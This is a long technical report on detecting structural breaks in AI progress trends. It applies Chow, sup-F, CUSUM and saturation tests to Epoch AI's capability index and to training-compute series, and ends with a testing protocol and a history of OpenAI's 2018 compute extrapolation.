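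One set of forecasts from Hendry and Mizon's artificial data failed in the same way, even though the forecaster knew the outside variable's future values. In *An Open-model Forecast-error Taxonomy* (2011), Hendry and Mizon also found that forecasting the outside variable reduces the bias only if the forecast is closer to the variable's new mean than to its old one. A separate forecast of compute therefore helps after a slowdown only if it reflects some of the slowdown.

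GPT-5 is an example of a shift in the relation between training compute and benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 scored 150 on the ECI and GPT-4.5 scored 137.6. A forecaster who knew GPT-5's compute exactly but used the old equation would have forecast a score below GPT-4.5's.

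The explanation is post-training, the further training a model gets after its initial run on huge amounts of text. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for the initial run as for post-training. Epoch AI estimates that new reasoning techniques let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the compute in the initial run. On the two estimates of b, a tenfold saving is equivalent to a gain of 9 to 15 points, so the 12-point rise is about what one would expect.

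### Breaks that have happened and breaks still to come

An "unobserved" break can mean one that has already happened without the forecaster noticing, or one that hasn't happened yet. Hendry's remedies work only on breaks that have already happened.

OpenAI's o1 came out on 17 December 2024 with an ECI score of 142.7, 8.4 points above the non-reasoning line. Someone who suspected a break could then have applied an intercept correction, which adds the latest miss to every later forecast. That would have raised the forecast for June 2026 from 143.7 to 152.1 and cut the miss from 18 points to 10. The rest of the miss comes from the slope, which an intercept correction doesn't change. Re-estimating growth from the newest records would also adjust the slope, but a few new records give a very noisy estimate.

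In the summer of 2024, forecasters had no past miss to add to their forecasts. Hendry reports that when a forecast starts before a break and runs past it, a model that returns to its old mean and a model in differences, which has no mean to return to, have the same bias. If the break comes s years into the forecast, the error after h years is J + (b* − b) × (h − s), where J is the jump at the break and b and b* are the yearly growth before and after it. Suppose the ECI keeps rising 14.2 points a year for two years and then slows to 6.4 points a year, with no jump. A five-year forecast made today would end up 23 points too high, whichever method the forecaster used to fit the trend.

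Future breaks matter more for AI forecasts than for the quarterly forecasts in Hendry's examples. An economist who forecasts one quarter ahead can correct the model four times a year. Someone who forecasts in 2026 that AI will have some capability in 2031 can also revise the date every few months, but a government or company that has already acted on the first date has relied on a five-year forecast.

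### From a biased forecast to slower progress

A sceptic might use Hendry's result to argue that AI will progress more slowly than forecast, because AI forecasts extend straight lines, such forecasts fail when the slope shifts, and the slope will shift. Some of these claims are much better supported than others.

A shift in slope biases the forecast. This follows from the error formula, whatever the series measures. Only the size of the bias is open to dispute, since a small shift near the end of the forecast period adds little error.

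Hendry's theory doesn't predict how often breaks occur, so whether AI trends will break is an empirical question. He estimated that breaks occurred in about 15% of years in British GDP, but those years included two world wars and several changes of monetary regime, and there is no obvious reason to expect the same rate in AI training. Some technological trends have lasted a long time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says extrapolation has a reasonably good record on Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, but cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus.

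Hendry's argument does not imply that a break would slow progress. The error formula is the same whether b* is larger or smaller than b, and the change on the ECI in 2024 was upward. Anyone who expects a slowdown needs a separate reason. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) offers one, a model in which the gains from base models and from reasoning each follow an S-shaped curve. It predicts a plateau in the near future unless there is another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning. But S-shaped curves level off by construction, so the plateau is largely an assumption. The best ECI score rose from 156 in February 2026, when the paper came out, to 162 in June.

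If speed-ups and slowdowns are equally likely and equally large, the average error in the forecast level is zero, and the forecaster should widen the range around the line without moving the line. Errors in the arrival date don't cancel in the same way, because the time needed to reach a given level is inversely proportional to the slope. At 14.2 points a year, the index gains 30 points in 2.1 years. If the slope rises by 7.8, this takes 1.4 years, and if the slope falls by 7.8, it takes 4.7 years. The slowdown delays the date by more than two and a half years, while the speed-up brings it forward by less than one. The average arrival date is therefore later than the date on the trend line, even though a slowdown is no more likely than a speed-up.

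### How AI series differ from economic ones

Stock and Watson had 420 months of data for each of their American series, while the ECI's reasoning trend has thirteen records. Having so few records doesn't change the error formula, but it makes both b and b* hard to estimate. In Hendry's account, a model usually has the right mean for the past because the forecaster fitted it to plenty of data. The September 2024 example, where five records gave a slope of 2.3 points a year, suggests that for AI, misestimating the past slope can harm a forecast nearly as much as a break. The shortage of records also makes a recent bend weaker evidence that the trend has changed.

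The tests used to measure progress also change. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compares the time horizons of seven models on METR's old and new task suites. One doubling on the old suite corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. A forecaster who joined the two sets of results could therefore see growth speed up by a fifth from the change of suite alone. Seven models is a small sample, and Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 models measured on both suites.

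Investment in AI responds to forecasts, but economists have always had the same problem, because central banks and governments respond to forecasts too. If a developer expects one kind of training to yield less, it moves money elsewhere. OpenAI did something like this with GPT-5, when post-training offered better returns and it was under pressure from competitors. Such reactions can keep a capability trend straight while the trend in one of its inputs bends, or they can bend the capability trend if disappointing results frighten investors. Hendry noted the odd result that a mechanical forecast goes on predicting the same outcome however strongly policymakers react to it. A capability trend line has the same defect, since it gives the same value for 2031 whether developers double their budgets or halve them.

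### Returning to the line, or starting from the latest record

Economic models continued to fail long after a shift because they kept forecasting a return to the old mean. AI progress has no such mean, but a fitted trend line has the same effect because it forecasts that the next observation will be back on the line. In early January 2025, after o1 had scored 142.7, the trend line for non-reasoning models stood at 134.6, which implied that the record would fall by 8 points. The error is obvious in this case because a record can't fall, but it is much harder to see in a forecast for 2030.

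The usual alternative is a random walk with drift. It starts from the latest value and adds the average gain for each period, so a surprise permanently shifts the forecast. *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models* (Clements and Hendry, 2000) compares the two. It calls a series trend-stationary if it keeps returning to a fixed line and difference-stationary if its surprises accumulate.

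| | Trend line | Random walk with drift |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast h periods ahead | a + b(T + h) | latest value + b × h |
| Effect of a surprise | Gone by the next period | Permanent |
| Error variance if b is known | σ² at every horizon | σ² × h |
| Error variance if b is estimated | Grows with h² | Grows with h² |

Mistaking a random walk for a series that follows a trend line, or the reverse, gives a misleading standard error for growth. Clements and Hendry simulated series of 100 periods with average growth of 2.5% a period. When they fitted a trend line to a random walk, the reported standard error for growth was 0.043 percentage points, but the estimates varied by 0.51, twelve times as much. When they fitted a random walk to a series that followed a trend line, the reported standard error was ten times too large.

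For the ECI, the choice greatly changes the width of the forecast range. The standard formula for a trend line gave 204 plus or minus 6 for June 2029. If we treat the twelve gains between the thirteen records as steps of a random walk, with a variance proportional to the time between releases, the forecast is 207 plus or minus 29. This range is probably too wide, because some of the variation in the gains is measurement noise. OpenAI's o3, for example, beat the previous record by 2.4 points just 16 days after Google set it, which would be a very large gain for so short a time if both scores were exact. The trend line's range is probably too narrow, because a lasting improvement in training methods carries over into later models.

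Thirteen records are too few to settle which description is right, but Clements and Hendry give a reason to lean towards the random walk in short series. In simulations, even when the series returned slowly to a trend line, the random walk gave better forecasts from fewer than 50 observations because it has fewer quantities to estimate. In forecasts of Britain's national income from data starting in 1870, the random walk did better 25 and 50 years ahead, but the trend line did better at 75 and 100.

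Both models assume constant drift. A random walk starts from the latest value, so it absorbs a past jump in level, but a change in growth after the forecast origin biases both forecasts by (b* − b) × h. The 29 points therefore leave out the risk of a future break in the slope.

### Do compute and capability break together?

If the growth of compute does shift, co-breaking can still keep a forecast of capability accurate, as it did for the forecasts of British unemployment in the 2008 recession. Co-breaking means that each series shifts but some weighted combination of them does not. Here the combination would be capability − b × ln(compute), which is unaffected if capability growth falls by exactly b times the fall in the growth of ln(compute). A forecaster could then keep using the old equation with new figures for compute. Calendar time can't co-break with capability because it never shifts.

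*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) bases its forecast on an assumption of this kind. In its model, a time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which improves at a rate that depends on how much compute researchers have for experiments. Because compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to that of compute, so halving one would halve the other.

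They checked part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which the algorithms stay the same and only the size varies. A single slope between the logarithms of compute and time horizon fitted 30 data points well (R² = 0.91), though the relationship flattened somewhat for the largest models. They then used OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. This moved the forecast date for a one-month horizon at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the date was seven years later than if the trend had simply continued.

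How strongly capability follows compute depends mostly on what drives algorithmic progress. On Ho and colleagues' scale, compute growth of 5× a year adds about 0.27 units a year directly, and better algorithms add about 0.30. The total, 0.57, is close to the 0.55 they measured at the frontier. If compute growth falls to 2.2× a year, half as fast on a log scale, capability growth drops to 0.43 with algorithmic progress unchanged, or to 0.28 if algorithmic progress also halves. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) supports the larger drop, with evidence that growing compute budgets, rather than the passage of time, may account for most of the measured gains in algorithms. Both estimates are uncertain, because Ho and colleagues put the yearly compute saving from better algorithms anywhere between nothing and fiftyfold.

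Whitfill and colleagues say their main assumption is that compute, rather than researchers' labour, limits research. If AI systems could do enough of the research to speed it up without more compute, algorithms could keep improving while compute stagnated, and the two series would not break together.

There is little evidence so far for co-breaking. Growth on the ECI more than doubled after September 2024, but most of the leading models of that time used less than three times the training compute of GPT-4, which was then two and a half years old. METR's time horizons also sped up, with a trend of 3.6× a year since 2019 and 17× a year since 2024. If the logarithmic growth rates of compute and time horizons had stayed proportional, compute growth would have had to rise from 5× to about 35× a year. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on research compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion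 in 2025, and cheaper chips can't make up the difference. The equation relating compute to capability shifted, much as British money demand did after banks began paying interest on current accounts.

That does not rule out co-breaking in a future slowdown. Compute could cap progress even if better methods sometimes deliver more for the same compute. Hendry argued that two series will break together repeatedly only if one causes the other, and compute is clearly one cause of capability. But a forecaster would struggle to confirm co-breaking, because only seven of the 62 AI systems in Costa's sample have both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. None of the 35 open-weight models has a time horizon, and none of the closed models released in 2026 has a compute estimate.

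## How do break tests work, and what can they detect in a short AI series?

To test for a structural break, an analyst measures how much better two lines fit a series than one, and then works out how often chance alone would produce an improvement that large. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so a better fit is evidence of a break only if chance would rarely produce it. Econometricians designed these tests for series with hundreds of observations, while a frontier series in AI has ten or twenty.

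In December 2025 Epoch AI published a search for a break in the ECI. It scored 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a record. It then fitted two lines that meet at a breakpoint, trying 5,000 dates for it. The best fit put the break at 8 April 2024, with growth of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after. Anyone can rebuild the 17 records from Epoch AI's published scores, counting o1-mini but not the lower-scoring o1-preview, which came out on the same day. The rebuilt series gives the same slopes, and the worked examples below use it.

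### A break at a known date

The economist Gregory Chow's test, from 1960, is for a break whose date the analyst knows beforehand. The analyst fits one line to all n records and adds up the squared misses, which gives the residual sum of squares, RSS₁. Then the analyst lets the line change at the chosen date and gets a smaller sum, RSS₂. The test statistic is

F = [(RSS₁ − RSS₂) / q] ÷ [RSS₂ / (n − k)]

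where q is the number of extra coefficients and k is the number of coefficients in the two-line model. The top is the improvement per extra coefficient and the bottom is the typical squared miss that remains. Without a break, F is around 1 on average.

An obvious date to try on the ECI is 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. One line through the 17 records leaves a residual sum of 237. If the slope may change on that date and the two lines have to meet there, the sum falls to 159. There is one extra coefficient, and the two-line model has three in all (a starting level and two slopes), so

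F = (237 − 159) ÷ (159 / 14) = 6.9

The change in slope is significant at the 5% level because its F statistic exceeds 4.6, the value that chance alone would exceed in 5% of cases with 14 residual degrees of freedom.

That conclusion holds only if the analyst chose the date for a reason that did not come from the series. Few people would have picked September 2024 if scores had not jumped soon afterwards. The test also assumes that the errors around the trend are independent and have the same variance throughout. It is less likely to detect a break that happened at another date, because the fitted line then bends in the wrong place. Because this version requires the two lines to meet, it also misses a jump in level that leaves the slope unchanged.

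### A break at an unknown date

An analyst who doesn't know the break date can compute F at every possible date and take the largest value, which is the sup-F test. The largest of many F-statistics is usually well above 1 even in a series with no break, so it needs a higher critical value. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 1993) works out how this maximum behaves for a wide class of models. The critical values below, for one changing coefficient, come from Andrews's 2003 corrected table, which is based on 100,000 simulations.

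| Dates searched | 10% level | 5% level | 1% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| One date, the middle of the sample | 2.69 | 3.79 | 6.63 |
| Middle 70% of the sample | 7.12 | 8.68 | 12.16 |
| Middle 80% of the sample | 7.58 | 9.11 | 12.59 |
| Middle 90% of the sample | 8.13 | 9.71 | 13.17 |

Analysts leave out dates near the ends because they can't fit a line to one or two records. The manual for Stata's *estat sbsingle*, a command that runs this test, repeats Andrews's advice to drop 15% at each end when there is no better guide. Epoch AI dropped 10%, which makes the critical value 9.11. If the analyst had found September 2024 by searching, its F of 6.9 would fall short of that value.

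Epoch AI did not publish an F-statistic. It compared its models with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which adds a penalty of 2 to the misfit for each number the model estimates. A lower AIC is better:

AIC = n × ln(RSS / n) + 2k

One line, with two estimated numbers, scored 48.8. Two lines, with four (the fourth is the date), scored 43.6. Without the penalties the scores are 44.8 and 35.6, and the difference of 9.2 equals 17 × ln(RSS₁/RSS₂). The ratio of the residual sums is therefore e^(9.2/17), or 1.72, and

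F = (1.72 − 1) × 14 ≈ 10

An F of 10 is more than twice the 4.6 required when the break date is known. It only just exceeds the sup-F critical value of 9.11 and is well short of the 12.59 needed at the 1% level. According to the standard table, searching a series with no break would produce an F this large about 3% of the time. The likelihood-ratio form of the test uses the same critical values and gives 9.2, almost exactly the 9.11 threshold.

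Epoch AI's summary makes the evidence look stronger. It converts the AIC scores into odds of 13.5 to 1 for two lines over one, and the scores on a related criterion, the BIC, into odds of 5.7 to 1. Both criteria treat the break date as one ordinary parameter and do not account for the search over possible dates. With 17 records, the AIC favors two lines when the likelihood ratio is above 4, and the BIC does when it is above 5.7. According to the standard table, the largest likelihood ratio across the possible dates exceeds 7.58 by chance in a tenth of series with no break. Both thresholds are lower than that, so each criterion would favor two lines in more than a tenth of such series.

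### Why the standard table may not fit

Andrews's values are for large samples. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) reviews the conditions behind such tests, and an AI trend line fits several of them poorly. The usual theory assumes that the explanatory variables don't trend, or allows a trend only in a rescaled form, but the only explanatory variable in an AI trend line is time. In small samples, the tests can also find false breaks far too often if each miss from the trend line resembles the one before. Misses in a frontier series probably do resemble each other, since successive records often build on the same base model or training method.

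The problem is worse if AI capability behaves like a random walk with drift. Such a series wanders away from any straight line, so two lines usually fit it much better than one, even though its average growth rate never changed. Casini and Perron describe tests for a change in slope that stay valid whether surprises fade or accumulate. The tests combine or adjust the two kinds of regression, but they too rely on large-sample theory.

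The correct critical value for Epoch AI's search could be above or below 9.11. Correlated misses raise it. A line that bends in April fits almost as well if it bends in May, so a search for a bend amounts to fewer separate tries than a search for a jump, which lowers it. An analyst can estimate the chance of a false alarm with the fixed-regressor bootstrap, which Hansen (2012) describes in *Structural Breaks*. Here, the method would keep the 17 actual release dates, draw random misses of realistic size around a line with no break, run the whole search on the simulated series and store the largest F. After a few thousand repetitions, the share of stored values above 10 estimates the chance of a false alarm. Hansen's version requires independent misses, so an analyst who doubts that they are independent has to simulate correlated ones.

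Epoch AI used a bootstrap for a different purpose, to check how often two lines would score better than one on resampled data. It drew 2,000 samples of 17 records, with replacement, from the original 17. Two lines beat one on AIC in 90% of the samples and on BIC in about 80%. Epoch AI also calculated the ranges below by resampling the data and refitting the model each time.

| Quantity | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
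|---|---|---|
| Growth before the break, points a year | 6 | 11 |
| Growth after the break, points a year | 13 | 18 |
| Speed-up factor | 1.3× | 3.1× |
| Date of the break | 17 March 2023 | 19 August 2024 |

Every resampled set comes from data that already contain the bend, so the 90% figure shows how little the finding depends on particular records. It doesn't show the probability that the break is real, or how often a straight trend would produce the same bend. The interval for the break date covers 17 months and ends about three weeks before OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Casini and Perron report that such intervals can be too narrow when breaks are small, so that three-week gap means little. Epoch AI also did not compare its two lines with a smooth curve. Growth that sped up gradually would also fit two lines better than one, so a high F-statistic doesn't prove a sudden change.

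### The three oldest records

The F of 10 depends heavily on how the calculation treats the oldest records. The public ECI excludes models from before 2023 because few benchmarks cover them. Epoch AI relaxed that rule to get a longer series and warns that some of the early scores are very uncertain. In the rebuilt series, three early models (Gopher, GPT-3.5 and the first GPT-4) account for three quarters of the squared error left after the two-line fit. Gopher's score of 104 has an interval of 82 to 110, while the interval for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 is only 152 to 158.

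Leaving out the three oldest records (Gopher, GLaM and Megatron-Turing NLG, from December 2021 and January 2022) raises F at the same break date from 10 to about 61. The slope before the break falls to 4.5 points a year, and the slope after it rises slightly, to 16. With the full set, a line with one bend has to fit a steep rise from 104 to 119 in three months, two years of slow progress, and then fast growth after 2024. The early jump increases the line's typical error and hides much of the 2024 bend.

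If the early scores are just noisy, the published F statistic understates the evidence, because the test gives poorly measured models as much weight as well measured ones. If the scores are roughly right, the series has two bends, since growth slowed in 2022 and sped up in 2024. Epoch AI reports that its conclusions change little without the pre-2023 models, but dropping them leaves only GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to set the trend before April 2024, and two models are too few to measure a slope well. The case for faster growth after early 2024 is reasonably good, but its statistical strength depends on how the three early models are treated.

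### Several breaks

A single-break test can perform badly when there are two breaks, especially if they offset each other. Suppose growth slows for a year and then recovers. A trend line with only one bend could bend at the start of the slowdown or at the end, but neither would fit much better than a straight line. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the search to any number of breaks. For each number, they consider every way of dividing the series into segments, fit each segment separately, and keep the division with the smallest sum of squared errors. The analyst can then test no break against one, one against two, and so on.

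The computation is easy, because a series of 17 records has at most 153 possible segments and the algorithm can reuse them. Casini and Perron advise against adding breaks until a test finds no more, because this often stops too early. They recommend starting with a double maximum test, which compares having no breaks with having any number up to a limit such as five. They also cite a proof that finding breaks one at a time fails for bends in a trend line, although it works for shifts in a mean.

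Short series limit this method more than any other. Any two records lie exactly on a line, so each segment needs at least three to show any scatter, and preferably many more. Fitting three separate lines to 17 records means estimating six coefficients and two break dates, or eight numbers in total. An analyst with that much freedom can usually come up with an explanation for every fluctuation.

### The newest records

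Forecasters care most about a break at the end of the series, which the sup-F test doesn't check for. *End-of-Sample Instability Tests* (Andrews, 2003) introduces a test for this case that works even if only one observation follows the suspected break. It compares how badly the newest m observations fit the model with how badly earlier runs of m consecutive observations fit it. If the newest run fits worse than 95% of the earlier ones, the test rejects stability at the 5% level. The test doesn't require normally distributed errors, as the Chow test does when so few observations follow the break, but the errors do have to behave the same way throughout the stable period.

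Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 in November 2026 shows the limit of this method. It was about 6 points above the line through the thirteen reasoning records up to June, which miss that line by about 1.2 points on average. The newest miss is the largest of the fourteen. But if nothing had changed, each of the fourteen would have the same chance of being the largest, so this would happen one time in 14, or 7%. No single score, however high, could reach the 5% level with fewer than nineteen earlier records.

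A longer history makes the comparison more precise, but it doesn't add observations after the break. *Testing for Structural Stability in the Whole Sample* notes that such tests are not consistent, meaning that the chance of finding a real break doesn't approach certainty as the sample grows. McCracken, of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, found in simulations that tests for breaks near the ends of a sample sometimes need large samples for reasonable power. Casini (2018), in *Tests for Forecast Instability and Forecast Failure under a Continuous Record Asymptotic*, points out that a test comparing average errors over long periods can also miss a short disturbance, because the good years before and after dilute the bad ones.

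### Watching a series as it grows

Rerunning a break test at the 5% level after every release raises the overall chance of a false alarm above 5%. If twelve monthly tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Successive tests share most of their data, so the true figure rises more slowly, but it still approaches 100% as testing continues. *Monitoring Structural Change* (Chu, Stinchcombe and White, 1996) proposed procedures that keep the overall false-alarm rate fixed however long monitoring continues.

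One break test is the CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. The analyst fits the model to a stretch believed to be stable, then divides each new forecast error by its expected size and adds the result to a running total. Random errors partly cancel, so after N observations a total of about √N above or below zero is normal. After a break, the errors tend to have the same sign, so the total grows in proportion to N. The test signals a break when the total crosses a boundary that widens over time.

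In simulations, Chu and colleagues found that the time to detection depends on the size of the change. This follows from how the CUSUM adds up forecast errors. If every error is one standard unit too high, the total after four observations is 4, twice its normal size of 2. If every error is only half a unit too high, the total takes sixteen observations to reach twice its normal size, so halving the shift quadruples the wait. At the ECI's recent pace of about seven new records a year, the wait grows from seven months to more than two years. The method also assumes that the stable stretch contains no break, since one would distort the forecasts from the start.

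### Hendry's saturation method

Hendry and his co-authors took a different approach, which does not fix the number of breaks or exclude the ends of the sample. In *Detecting Location Shifts during Model Selection by Step-Indicator Saturation*, Castle, Doornik and colleagues (2015) add one variable to the regression for every date in the series. Each variable equals 1 up to its date and 0 afterwards, so a large coefficient marks a location shift. A regression can't estimate as many of these variables as there are observations, so the simplest version of the method enters half of them and keeps the significant ones, does the same with the other half, and then tests all the ones it kept together.

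The analyst sets a strict significance level for keeping a step, such as 1%. A stable series of 100 observations would then produce about one false step on average, and a series of 17 would produce about 0.17. In simulations by Castle and colleagues, the false-step rate stayed close to the chosen level, and the method found real shifts more often than an earlier version that uses a separate marker for each observation.

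On an AI trend, the steps belong in the growth rate, because a change in slope is a shift in average growth. Trend-indicator saturation instead works on the level of the series, replacing each step with a line that bends at that date. Both methods struggle with 17 records. Fitting a trend line and half of the indicators uses up ten of them, leaving seven to measure the scatter, and a step at the last record could reflect either a lasting shift or one unusual model. Hendry (2023) adds that the step method works well when a series keeps responding to its own past in the same way, so it is less dependable if that response also changes.

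### How large must a break be?

The smallest break a test can detect depends on the standard error of the change in slope. The table starts from the thirteen reasoning-model records, spaced evenly at 1.7 months with a typical miss of 1.2 points, and assumes that growth changes right after the last record. Each entry is the smallest change, in points a year, that a test at the 5% level would detect about 80% of the time. The figures are approximate and assume independent misses.

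| New records after the break | Time after the break | Date known | Date unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5 months | 15 | 19 |
| 4 | 7 months | 7 | 9 |
| 8 | 14 months | 4 | 5 |
| 13 | 23 months | 2.5 | 3.5 |

The reasoning trend rises about 14 points a year. After three and a half months, an analyst could detect a doubling or a complete halt, but only if the date of the change were known. A slowdown to 6.4 points a year, the rate for non-reasoning models, would take about seven months to detect with a known date and somewhat longer without one. A change of 2 or 3 points a year would take about two years to detect, though it would shift a five-year forecast by 10 to 15 points.

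Ho and colleagues studied the same question with simulated data. In a typical run, they generated 600 models over ten years, with capability rising steadily until it accelerated in 2027, and 30 benchmarks whose difficulty rose without accelerating. They scored each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and kept only scores between 5% and 95%. They then estimated the capability scale from the scores alone, picked out the frontier models and fitted two lines, as Epoch AI did later. They counted an acceleration as detected if the second slope exceeded the first by a set factor.

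When noise was moderate and every model accelerated, detecting a doubling of the growth rate took two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, and raising it from half the baseline to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. Detecting a fourfold speed-up took only slightly less time than detecting a doubling.

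The method's speed came with many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. This happens because the method compares the two slopes without accounting for how uncertain they are, and a slope fitted to a handful of records can double by chance. If a real acceleration had a 20% chance of happening in some period and the method never missed one, an alarm would be right only about 40% of the time. Ho and colleagues call the method ad hoc and recommend it for flagging cases that deserve a closer look.

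On the real scores, the method put a break in April 2024, with growth rising from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year on the scores' original scale. That is a factor of 1.95, just under the study's threshold of 2, so it did not count as a detection. The simulations also used more data than the field provides. The main example had 60 models a year, and others ranged from 40 to 120, while Epoch AI's set of 149 models over four years averages about 37 a year.

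### What AI data do to the tests

A frontier series is a running maximum, so it can show a false speed-up and delay the detection of a slowdown. If the best model of a period ranks first partly because of a lucky score, the record overstates real ability, and the overstatement grows with the number of models competing. If scores carry a random error of 2 points, the best of forty equally able models will score about 1.2 points higher on average than the best of ten. A surge in releases can therefore look like a small speed-up. During a slowdown, new records stop coming. GPT-4 held the top score for almost a year from March 2023, and a list of records has no entry for any of those months. A regression on the records can't detect such a slowdown until another model sets a new record.

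Releases are unevenly spaced. The rebuilt series has two gaps of almost a year, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 are a week apart. Trimming 10% of the records therefore leaves a different set of possible break dates than trimming 10% of the time span. A burst of releases also adds less information than the same number of independent observations, because models from the same month tend to share methods and measurement errors.

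Epoch AI refits the whole ECI as new scores arrive, so each update can change old models' values. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 in the data for the December 2025 search and 142.7 in a later version. Such shifts are small, but a series that joins old values from one version to new values from another can show a jump that doesn't come from any model. METR's change of task suites, which turned one doubling into about 1.2 doublings, is a larger example of the same problem.

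Benchmarks also have ceilings, and faulty questions keep even a perfect model below 100%. If most of the tests in an index are close to their ceilings, the index seems to grow more slowly until someone adds harder tests. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks on which few models score well.

Many training compute values are estimates. Epoch AI puts GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, with a 90% interval from 0.8 to 4.4 × 10²⁵. The top of that range is more than five times the bottom, a difference equal to about a year of growth at the recent trend. For some models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, the compute figures in Epoch AI's notes are inferred from benchmark scores. Using those figures to test whether the relation between compute and capability has broken would be circular, because a model with better algorithms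 would appear to have used more compute.

### A protocol for testing a compute, data or benchmark series

The steps below work for all three kinds of series. They take more effort than reading a slope off a chart, and most of that effort goes into the simulation.

1. Before looking at the result, write down which models count, where the series starts and what a break would mean, such as a lasting change in slope. If an outside event suggests a date, write that down too. Only a date from this step can use the Chow critical value.
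2. Put compute and dataset size on a logarithmic scale and leave the ECI as it is. Take all scores from one version of an index, and drop any compute figure that someone inferred from benchmark results. Save a copy of the data.
3. Keep the models that did not set records, with their dates and error ranges, because the simulation needs them. Add the current date and the standing record to the chart, so that a long wait for a new record is visible.
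4. Fit one line and then two lines that meet, with at least three or four records on each side of every candidate date. Record the largest F, its date and both slopes. Repeat with lines that need not meet, to allow for a jump.
5. Simulate the search on series with no break. Draw true abilities along a straight trend, add measurement error and some correlation between neighbouring models, use the real release dates, take the running maximum and run the same search. Do this a few thousand times. The share of runs whose largest F is at least as high as the real one is the p-value.
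6. Repeat the simulation with breaks put in on purpose, for example growth that halves or doubles a year before the end. If the search finds a halving in only one run in five, failing to find one in the real series says almost nothing about stability.
7. Test for two breaks as well as one, and compare the lines with a smooth curve. Remove each record in turn, and then the oldest few together. Report any omission that moves the p-value across 5% or greatly changes a slope, as leaving out the three oldest records does to the earlier slope in Epoch AI's series.
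8. Report intervals for the two slopes and for the date. For compute, redraw every estimate from its error range in each simulation, since an error in one large model can bend the whole line.
9. To keep watching the series, decide in advance how often to test. With eight tests over two years, requiring a p-value below 0.6% each time keeps the total risk of a false alarm under 5%. Treat one surprising record as a reason to check the measurement, and wait for several misses on the same side before changing the trend.

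## Have the compute and data trends broken before?

Researchers have estimated the training compute of AI systems back to the 1950s, much further back than any benchmark goes. The trend has changed at least three times. Growth sped up around 2010, the largest training runs jumped far above the rest in late 2015, and growth at the frontier slowed around 2018, the year OpenAI published the best-known extrapolation of the series.

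### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling

In May 2018 OpenAI's "AI and Compute" reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown roughly tenfold a year. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program of October 2017, had used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, the image-recognition model that made deep learning popular. OpenAI's researchers counted the operations directly where a published description allowed it. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their speed, the training time and an assumed utilisation, usually 33%. They aimed to be right within a factor of two or three.

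OpenAI wrote that past trends could not show how long the growth would last, but thought it could continue for several more years, citing new AI chips and better ways of running many chips in parallel.

AlphaGo Zero used about 3 × 10²³ operations. July 2025 came 93 months later, so the line reaches

3 × 10²³ × 2^(93/3.4) ≈ 5 × 10³¹

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released that month, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so the extrapolation is about 100,000 times too high. The table repeats the calculation with other starting points and with the growth rate of 4–5× a year that Epoch AI proposed in 2024.

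| Starting model | Growth | Forecast for July 2025 | Forecast ÷ Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | Doubling every 3.4 months | 5 × 10³¹ | 100,000 |
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 5× a year | 7.5 × 10²⁸ | 150 |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 5× a year | 1.1 × 10²⁷ | 2.3 |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 4× a year | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | 0.7 |
| Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | 5× a year | 6.5 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 |
| Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | 4× a year | 4.5 × 10²⁶ | 0.9 |

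The wrong slope accounts for a little under three of the five orders of magnitude. The rest comes from starting at AlphaGo Zero, which was an unusually expensive project. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites rough cost estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero and $4.6 million for GPT-3, which came out almost three years later. The newer rate did well in the two Gemini Ultra rows, which are its fairest test because Epoch AI published the rate a year before Grok 4 existed.

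OpenAI's compute trend broke almost immediately. Alex Lyzhov pointed this out in an early 2021 forum post, *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*. By his count, the compute used in the largest training run doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018 but less than once between 2018 and 2021. Staying on the trend would have required a run about 100 times the size of GPT-3's, costing $200 million to $1.5 billion.

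Lohn and Musser (2022), however, wrote in *AI and Compute*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that the 3.4-month doubling had continued "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3. By their figures, GPT-3 took about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days (one is a day's work for a computer that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second), while the trend line stood at 20,000. That shortfall is easy to miss on a log chart that covers a 600,000-fold rise. By the end of 2021 the trend line had passed a million petaFLOPS-days, more than 250 times what GPT-3 took.

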